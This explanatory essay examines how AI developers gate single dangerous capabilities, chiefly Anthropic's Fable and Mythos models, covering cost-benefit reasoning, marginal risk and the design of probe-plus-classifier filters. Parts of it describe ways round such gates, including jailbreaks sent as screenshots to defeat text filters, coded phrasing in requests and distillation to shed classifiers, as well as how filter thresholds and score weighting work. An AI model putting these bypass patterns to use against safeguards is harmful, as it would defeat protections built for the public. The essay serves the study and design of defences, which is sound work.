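# Releasing an AI model while gating one dangerous capability

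## What it means to gate one capability of a released model

An AI developer can release a model to the public but withhold one of its abilities, such as writing software exploits or helping to design viruses. The clearest current example is from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, which released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit its work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplies it only to organisations that have applied and passed a check. Prices for both start at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. An organisation that moves from Fable to Mythos gets the same model with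 fewer restrictions on its abilities.

The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026 and shows that gating can leave a model's other capabilities almost unchanged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with them, describes "two configurations" of one set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 except where its safeguards trigger. Anthropic passes those requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so Fable 5 then scores about as well as Opus 4.8. This handoff is called a fallback. The November models show the same pattern. In the results that accompany Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. In early data from the June launch, Anthropic found that more than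 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure is an average across all users, and a virologist or a security tester could trigger the safeguards far more often.

A capability gate is any measure that withholds one capability of an otherwise released model from most users. The measure can be a filter around the model, a habit of refusal that the developer trains into it, or a choice of training data that keeps it from learning the skill. The developer usually still gives some users access, after checking who they are and what they want the capability for. Developers call this trusted access, though verified access is a plainer name. They can also lift the safeguards on one subject and keep those on another. In June, members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software, got the model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic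 planned a third version of the same weights for biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still in place.

Gating "one capability" can mean restricting several kinds of request, and a gate tends to withhold much more than the capability that worries its builders. Fable 5's new safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and help with building rival frontier models. Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, not only those about designing dangerous viruses, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release the model sooner.

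### Four other choices

The simplest alternative is to release every capability. Complete examples are now hard to find among the leading hosted models, because even developers who worry little about one capability tend to filter another. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests, but Anthropic has put filters against chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models.

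At the other extreme, a developer can hold back the whole model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing's partners. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the restriction necessary. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) wrote that the general-purpose model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The drawback is that people who want the model for accounting or translation can't use it, because it can also find vulnerabilities in software. A gate is meant to avoid this drawback, and two months later Fable 5 had one instead of a general ban.

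Developers can also release smaller versions first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, publishing a version with 124 million parameters in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, according to *Staged release*, a forum post on the practice. The post also argues, with some reason, that the term has since become vague. For models that people can reach only through a developer's service, staged release may mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a few users, or switching off some functions, and the last of these overlaps with capability gating. The GPT-2 kind differs from gating because a smaller model is worse at everything, whereas a gated one keeps its full strength outside the gated area. Staged release is also expected to end, unlike a gate.

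The remaining choice is to publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Such an open-weight model isn't necessarily open source in the usual sense, because the developer often keeps the training code and data private. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) places the release options on a scale, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through apps and paid APIs, to models whose weights, code and data are all free to download. Filters and verified access belong to the middle of that scale, where people can use a model without having a copy of it.

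### Why the gate depends on who runs the model

On a hosted service, the model runs on computers the developer controls, and every request passes through them. The developer can add a safety classifier there, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those in a gated area. The developer can also tighten or loosen the classifier for all users at once, or exempt a named customer.

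Anthropic has already made most of these moves with Fable. Within two days of the June launch, it changed the safeguard on building frontier models to hand such requests to an Opus model. It later altered the biology safeguards to cut false positives, meaning harmless requests that the gate blocks, according to an announcement listed on its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. Between those two changes, it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether for a time. Mythos 5 came back for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on it. Anthropic could shut the models off only because customers had never held copies of them.

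None of this works on weights that people have downloaded. The classifier is a separate program, so a user who runs the model at home can leave it out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. The developer can't take the model back either. Bengio and colleagues point out that model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, and that this stops many casual users. A determined person can still find another copy, and no one can make users install a corrected version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release. The only kind of gate that might survive a download is a gap in what the model learned.

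A developer can gate a hosted model now and publish its weights later, but cannot gate the model once the weights are public. When it is unclear how dangerous a capability is, that is a fair argument for starting with the gate. The argument assumes that nobody steals the weights, because a stolen copy of Mythos would have no gate. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

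### Why blocking bad requests is difficult

Much of what a gate covers is dual-use, and the same request can often serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives the example of adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into the body. The company asked several AI models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics so that no model could have seen the answers. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, though Anthropic had never trained them for the task. Someone designing a therapy needs this skill, and someone designing a dangerous virus might need it too. A classifier that is given only the request cannot distinguish between these users, which is the main reason for checking users as well as requests.

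The harm a capability can do depends on uplift, meaning what the model lets a malicious user do beyond what other available tools allow. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well two groups do the same task, one with the model and the other with only a tool such as internet search. Even the people who run the tests can be unsure of the answer. In its *System Card*, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with making known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could give significant uplift to attackers with ample resources. Uplift can shrink while the model stays the same, because an attacker gains little from getting past the gate if a free model with equal skill is available.

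People who want to get past the gate have two main methods. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once. Jailbreak prompts can also be images. While preparing GPT-4 to accept images, OpenAI tested an attack in which the user typed a jailbreak prompt, took a screenshot and sent the picture. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) notes that software that searches text for known jailbreaks doesn't work against this attack.

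Distillation is slower and doesn't require asking any forbidden questions. A developer collects large numbers of a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The copy gains some of the strong model's ability without the classifiers around it. Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to distill earlier Claude models, which is why Fable's safeguards cover distillation as well as hacking and biology.

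### What developers have withheld so far

The practice is older than current worries about cyberattacks and viruses. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and said OpenAI was not sure it was right.

When OpenAI opened GPT-4's image analysis to the public in September 2023, it steered the model to refuse to identify people in photographs because of privacy, the law and the risk of bias. In the company's tests, the model refused more than 98% of the time. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* observed that the public version would not name even celebrities. Blind people who tested the system through the app Be My Eyes had pleaded to know what the people around them looked like,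 and OpenAI was working on a compromise that would describe faces to them without giving names.

The voice case of March 2024 looks most like Fable and Mythos. OpenAI's Voice Engine already supplied the preset voices in ChatGPT, and the same model could imitate a particular person from a 15-second recording. OpenAI let only a small group of partners imitate real voices, citing the risk of misuse in an election year (*Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, 2024). The Japan Times (2024) reported that about 10 developers had access, though the company had first planned on as many as 100.

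In 2026 Anthropic gated exploit development on the grounds that Mythos-class models make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. It also gated research biology because it no longer trusted its older, narrower block on bioweapons questions to be enough.

The evidence behind these decisions has grown firmer. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing at what people might do with fluent text, but by April 2026 Anthropic could point to working discoveries in software that nearly everyone uses. Evidence that a capability is dangerous does not, however, show that gating it does any good. That depends on whether the gate holds when skilled people try to get past it or pose as the users it is meant to admit, and whether it still matters once others offer the same capability without a gate. Someone also has to decide when to remove the gate, because it has no expiry date and burdens legitimate users for as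 long as it remains.

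## When withholding one capability reduces harm

A gate prevents harm only when it stops someone who had no other way to do the damage, and it costs legitimate users something every month. A simple model can weigh these effects against each other. It has four terms:

- H is the harm per month that malicious users would do if the capability were open to everyone.
- s(t) is the share of that harm that could not happen by other means, t months after release. It is close to 1 when nothing else can do the job, and it falls towards 0 as substitutes appear.
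- L is the leakage, the share of harmful use that gets through the gate, whether by bypass or through approved users.
- c is the monthly loss to legitimate users, including the defence forgone when people who protect systems can't use the capability.

The gate is worth keeping for as long as

H × s(t) × (1 − L) > c

The left side is the harm the gate prevents each month. Both sides need the same unit, but it is hard to measure a small chance of an epidemic in the same unit as the loss of an afternoon of a biologist's work.

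Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 100, L is 0.2, c is 20, and s falls linearly from 1 to 0 over six months. At launch the gate prevents 80 units of harm a month at a cost of 20. The harm it prevents shrinks as substitutes improve, and equals the cost at month 4.5. By then the gate has prevented 225 units and cost 90, for a net gain of 135. Keeping it for twelve months produces no net gain, because it prevents 240 units in the first six months and none after that, but costs 240 over the year.

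The result is sensitive to each term:

| Change to the example | Gate stops paying | Net gain if lifted then |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4.5 | 135 |
| A substitute already covers half the harm at launch (s falls from 0.5 to 0) | Month 3 | 30 |
| Leakage is 0.6 | Month 3 | 30 |
| Leakage is 0.8 | At launch | 0 |
| The gate shuts out more defenders, so c is 50 | Month 2.25 | 34 |
| Substitutes take twelve months to catch up | Month 9 | 270 |

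Halving the harm that the gate prevents cuts the net gain by more than three quarters, because the loss to legitimate users stays the same. The straight-line decline in s is also a simplification. If no substitute appeared for six months and someone then published the weights of an equally good model, s would stay at 1 until publication and then drop to 0. The gate would produce a gain of 360 over those six months and a loss of 20 in every month after them.

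*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposed an earlier test of this kind, which multiplies two ratios. The first is the total harm from a capability's misuses divided by the total benefit from its uses. The second is the share of misuse that a restriction stops divided by the share of legitimate use it stops. A product above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it blocks benefit, which is the test above with s fixed at 1. This version doesn't account for substitutes or change over time, so a restriction that passes on the first day appears to pass forever.

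### The harm that would happen anyway

The idea behind s comes from a dispute about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that studies of misuse rarely showed what such models added to existing dangers. They proposed measuring marginal risk, the extra risk a release creates beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. To measure it, an analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence of what the model adds. The analyst then assesses how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies against this list and found six incomplete.

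They reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the same models. They then knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at it with an open model. Given what Mythos Preview had found by April 2026, the same comparison would hardly show a low marginal risk for a model of its class.

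The other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent, where they found considerable marginal risk. Open image models run on a phone or a laptop, and users can tune them to depict a particular person, which takes far less skill than using Photoshop. The marginal risk of a new model depends on what people can already do. The first open image models added a lot to what people could do with Photoshop, but people have already downloaded those models, so the next one will add little. Gating it would prevent little of the harm, however severe that harm is.

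OpenAI had to make this comparison in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on one of the tests, which covered practical know-how relevant to biological weapons, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and the DeepSeek and Kimi models did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the release could add new capabilities for biological misuse. The similar scores suggest that s is low, though it may not be zero.

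According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. A single comparison on release day isn't enough, because people can later fine-tune an open model to remove its protections. As a result, s can fall even if nobody releases anything new.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk alone can't determine whether to release a model, because their framework leaves out the benefits of releasing it and the downsides of not releasing it. In the formula, c covers both the benefits and the downsides.

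### Whether access helps attackers or defenders more

H and c are connected because defenders often need the same capability as attackers. After the argument over GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examined when publishing dangerous research does more to help people misuse it than to help others protect against it.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It makes the most difference to people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people will now work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

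Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Some viruses are even harder to defend against because nobody can make a vaccine for them. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws on average, since AI can imitate people. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no patch can change that.

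The same reasoning applies to model access, but it leads to different conclusions for the two capabilities that Anthropic now gates. Defenders gain a great deal from a model that finds software flaws, so they lose a lot when they are shut out, but their repairs last. This favours a short gate that opens early to defenders. Defenders gain less from a model that can design viruses. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) warn in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents made with a weaker one. A longer gate makes more sense there, though it still holds back researchers who want to make medicines.

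The Goldilocks zone also shows that the formula is simplified, because multiplying s by (1 − L) assumes that people who can get past the gate are no more likely than anyone else to have a substitute. In practice, the people who can get past the gate and the people who have a substitute are probably the same skilled people. Suppose that half the harm could happen by other means and that a fifth of harmful use leaks through. By the formula, the gate prevents 40% of the harm. If everyone who could get past the gate also had a substitute, the true figure would be 50%. Leakage may therefore matter a little less than the table suggests, unless the person who finds a jailbreak posts it online for less skilled people to use.

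### What a delay can buy

Substitutes appear because it keeps getting cheaper to reproduce a capability. Pilz and colleagues describe training as a way of turning money into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h converts it into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance p. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, so the same i buys more p every year, and the same p costs less. Training a program to classify images from a standard test set with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders therefore reach a dangerous capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually by individuals. The others get it much sooner if a big developer publishes its weights, because they don't have to train a model themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight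 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, concludes that governments can't contain a fixed capability forever. A rule about the most advanced models only has to cover the few companies able to build them, but a rule about models that can help novices engineer smallpox has to cover more people each year, as such models get cheaper to build. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Uranium remained a bottleneck in the real world, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* observes that nuclear controls were enormously costly even so.

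Toner would rather use the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use that time to help power and water companies rework their security, or to build the newest models into defensive software. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiling protective equipment, and much of this needs no AI. Toner also supports modest efforts to lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of keeping frontier models private for a while.

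*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures against AI misuse by the point at which they interrupt an attack. If criminals use AI to write phishing emails, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train employees to recognise the emails and give fewer employees access to sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that a theft does less damage (remedy). These measures still work after everyone has the model. The paper recommends staged release to give society more time to put them in place.

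The monthly test misses part of this benefit because that part arrives after the gate is lifted. In the example, suppose that software repairs would cut H from 100 to 60. If everyone got the capability at once, defenders would be busy responding to attacks and would finish the repairs in month 8. With early access behind a gate, they would finish in month 4. The gate would then prevent only 16 units a month, so the developer should lift it, having gained 133 units. The early repairs would save another 40 units a month until month 8, or 160 in all. This brings the total gain to 293 units, more than half of it from the earlier repairs.

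If defenders do nothing with the time, the gate may be worth less than 135. The formula treats harm as a monthly flow, which suits a crime like ransomware, where a month without attacks reduces the total harm. But a group planning one biological attack can wait for a substitute, and then the gate will have postponed the harm without reducing it. Defenders may also act too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and Toner accepts that a buffer could be too short. Six months is enough time to patch a web browser, but probably not to replace the old equipment in a country's hospitals.

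### Releasing everything, or nothing

Releasing every capability has a net benefit of zero in the example, because without a gate legitimate users lose nothing and no harm is prevented. It is better than gating when c, the loss to legitimate users, is larger than the harm a gate would prevent, usually because good substitutes exist or the gate lets through much of the misuse. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how to give cyber defenders an advantage through AI, suggests that developers may prefer to promote access when open models already match their own.

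*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why developers have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Developers can't share a model's files in a way that permits only good uses. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text, so users either couldn't run it or found substitute code online and got the full model working. People can use a hosted model without having its files, so its developer can keep L well below 1 without giving up the benefits of the entire model.

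Holding back the whole model also stops most of the harm that leaks through the gate. In the example, that leakage is at most 20 units of harm a month. Holding back the model would be better than gating only if the harmless work people would do with it were worth less than that, which seems unlikely for a leading general-purpose model. The case for holding it back is stronger if the filters aren't ready. With leakage of 0.9, the gate prevents only 10 units a month, and holding back the model could prevent up to 90 more.

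*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months. According to *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February, but its cybersecurity safeguards weren't ready until June. Amodei said that many companies used the interval to strengthen their systems. He was describing his own company's decision, but the reasoning is sound if the safeguards really were that weak in February.

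Neither gating a capability nor withholding the whole model affects how the developer uses the model internally. Lawfare warns that some of the most serious future risks might come from this internal use.

### Do gates hurt defenders more than attackers?

Many security professionals think that withholding a capability can hurt defenders more than attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* criticises developers for deciding on access by looking at a capability's bad uses, without checking whether important defenders could use it safely. Attackers can use other models, such as open ones just behind the frontier, stolen ones or, if they work for an intelligence service, its own. If only defenders obey the restriction, they become steadily more vulnerable, which the report calls an "offensive overhang". Attackers also start with an advantage, since they need only one exploitable flaw and defenders have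 to deal with all of them. In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the security company Veracode, asked whether a given restriction meaningfully reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer".

A developer can gate a capability and still give defenders access to it. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends wide access for low-risk capabilities, controlled access for riskier ones and denial by default for the most dangerous, with exceptions for at least a few defenders. It suggests giving priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. If a supplier fixes its product, customers who have never used the model are safer too.

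This reply is convincing for a browser or an operating system, where one company can repair everyone's copy. It is weaker for a school or a hospital that set up its own network badly, which may not pass the vetting or have anyone able to use the model. Admitting many more organisations would help, but each is another possible leak. The objection therefore defeats a gate with no verified access and counts heavily against one that admits people slowly. If the main suppliers get access quickly, the objection's strength depends on how much smaller defenders would have done with an open model.

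### Are dangerous models coming anyway?

The export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using the models. Several experts quoted in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* thought this was misdirected. Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer of the consulting firm TPO Group, said it was myopic to assume that competitors had not developed similar capabilities or would not do so. The security researcher Bruce Schneier said that smaller, cheaper open models could match Mythos if people prompted them more skilfully. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, had said in April that the world should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months".

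If competitors will have the capability in six months, a gate can do some good before then, and the whole gain of 135 in the example comes from that period. If they have it at launch, the gate's benefits may never outweigh its drawbacks. Schneier's remark about prompting implies an intermediate case, in which skilled attackers already have a substitute and unskilled ones don't. A gate would still stop the unskilled attackers, and its value would depend on how much of the harm they would do.

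Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the chance that someone else will publish the same work. Otherwise, every developer can use the others as an excuse. But a single defector can undo everyone else's restraint, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

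The rule seems right for a law or an agreement that covers all the leading developers, because either would delay substitutes. It is much less convincing for one company that knows a rival will publish an equivalent model next month. That company should use the value of s it faces, while allowing for the possibility that the rival will gate its own model in response.

### Is "too dangerous" just good marketing?

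When a developer calls its model dangerous, it also implies that the model is powerful. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* parodies the resulting sales pitch as "Get the tech that's too dangerous to be released!" The technology writer Om Malik makes a related complaint in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026). In ancient Greek, a mythos was a story people accepted without checking, and Malik thinks Anthropic wants the public to treat its claims about the model the same way.

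Amodei replies that restraint cost Anthropic money. As Constantin reported, the company also turned away firms under Chinese control, and the four-month delay used up part of its lead over competitors. This is some evidence of sincerity, but a delay that hurts a company can still be good publicity, and a company can sincerely overestimate how dangerous its product is. Motive doesn't settle the matter, however. Outsiders can confirm real flaws that a model finds in widely used software, whatever the company hoped to gain from the announcement. They have more trouble checking s and L, because they would need to compare the model with its rivals and attack the gate themselves. A developer that publishes frightening demonstrations but no comparison with existing tools has justified only H.

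A more serious version of this worry is that gates give too much power to whoever controls them. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. On this view, publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others do. Events in 2026 make a government role look less reassuring. After a request from the Trump administration, OpenAI planned to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers, whom the administration would reportedly approve one at a time. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the possibility that officials could use such a pause to influence what models tell people about politics. An independent body with published criteria would be a better judge than the seller or the White House, if it could decide within the few months when a gate is useful.

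## Filtering requests and sending them to a weaker model

Fable 5's gate is mostly a filter that runs alongside the model. Suppose a user pastes in the source code of a web server and asks Fable to write a working exploit for it. As Fable processes the request, it produces activations, the internal numbers it uses to work out an answer. A probe, which is a very small classifier that takes little compute to run, uses these activations to score how suspicious the exchange looks. Anthropic runs the probe on all of Fable's traffic. If the score is low, Fable answers as normal. If it is high, a larger classifier, itself a language model, examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

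A request for an exploit should be blocked. What happens next depends on how the user reached Fable. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to the newest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and a notice tells the user which model answered. Software that calls Fable through the API, the interface for other programs, gets only a refusal and a reason by default. Its developers can write code that tries another model, or they can turn on automatic fallback beforehand. If they do neither, their product may stop halfway through a job.

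Anthropic modelled this filter on an earlier one against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The filter has two stages mainly to save money. Having a second language model read every exchange takes a lot of computing, whereas the probe reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first version of the filter.

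The second stage also makes the probe's mistakes cheap, because a user whom the probe wrongly suspects gets another check before any refusal. Anthropic ran the weapons filter in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe had picked out. For each escalated exchange, the system calculated

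z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a raw score, and a final score above a set threshold meant a refusal. Fable's version may use different weights. Averaging helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. In tests, for example, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

Both classifiers keep scoring while the model writes its answer. The larger one also compares the answer with the request, since some answers look harmless on their own. For example, an answer may explain how to mix "food flavourings" after the user has set up that phrase as code for chemical reagents.

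### Training a classifier from written rules

The classifiers learn what to block from a document that Anthropic calls a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary language. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In their example about chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The restricted list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. They turned such rules into a classifier in five steps:

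1. A language model without the usual training to refuse wrote requests that covered every rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
2. Software varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The meaning stayed the same, so the label did too.
3. A language model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new attacks.
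4. The researchers added a pool of ordinary harmless requests, which they got from contractors and not from customers' conversations.
5. They trained the classifiers to predict the labels. The one that checked answers had to estimate, after every token, whether the finished answer would be harmful, so that the system could stop a bad answer partway through.

The permitted list is important because a classifier trained only on examples about nerve agents and small talk may flag harmless chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues found the list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier built in a similar way. Of its roughly 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 17% are ordinary harmless requests, and 48% are harmless requests that come close to breaking a particular rule.

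For Fable's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules, disguised them with the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most, and added attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, because it thinks they make large-scale abuse possible.

Written rules are fairly quick to change. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for biology to define exceptions for harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the rewriting took several weeks. But even good rules can't distinguish a hired security tester from a criminal who types the same words.

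### Four kinds of cybersecurity work

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, according to how much they would help attackers compared with defenders:

| Category | Examples | What Fable's filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems; sending stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its security); developing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
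| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging; installing security patches; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Some activities in the first category have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise getting past antivirus software or moving data out of a network to check that their alarms work. Anthropic still prohibits both because they could do so much harm and are common in real attacks.

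Many security professionals routinely do high-risk work. Because the filter can't check who is asking or whether the system's owner has agreed, Fable blocks this work for everyone, and professionals who need to do it have to apply for verified access.

Vulnerability finding appears in two of the categories. Anthropic blocks only what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them, and the company agrees with the common view in the security community that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. If many available models can find a flaw, an attacker gains little from using Fable, while the software's owner gains a chance to fix it, but a flaw that only Fable can find might give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits separately, because attackers can sometimes build an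 exploit from a public report or from the patch itself.

Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. A model that could find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today would not help them because every scanner detects it. The example applies s from the earlier formula, the share of harm that couldn't happen by other means, to one kind of request. Anthropic therefore has to keep comparing Fable with its rivals, or the filter will go on blocking vulnerability searches that no longer give anyone an advantage.

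The distinction makes sense but is hard to apply. "Find the security flaws in this code" is the same request whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or something only a top expert would notice, and nobody knows which until the search is over. This is probably one reason Fable blocks so much low-risk work. Defenders also lose out, because they most need Fable for the flaws that only it can find.

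### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and its developer chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic sets this threshold low enough to catch some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin includes some benign requests and much of the low-risk dual-use category.

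The margin allows for the classifier's errors. If the classifier scores a harmful request as somewhat less harmful than it is, the request may still fall inside the margin and be blocked. The margin also makes some bypasses less serious, because a person who gets slightly past the filter may get answers only to requests that Anthropic blocked out of caution.

Anthropic gave Fable a much wider margin than any earlier model because its classifiers weren't yet precise enough for a narrow one. It estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A crude classifier with a wide margin can catch as many harmful requests as a precise one with a narrow margin, but it also flags more legitimate requests.

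Filtering inconvenienced legitimate users more after the June suspension. Before bringing Fable back, Anthropic added a classifier to stop a reported bypass, and admitted that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic itself lists debugging as a benign use.

### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people if malicious requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are malicious. The filter catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

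| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| Total | 20,097 | 979,903 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 203 is correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of requests that are malicious (the base rate), d is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. In the example, b is 0.0001, d is 0.99 and f is 0.02. Raising d to 100% would add one correct flag. For half of all flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000.

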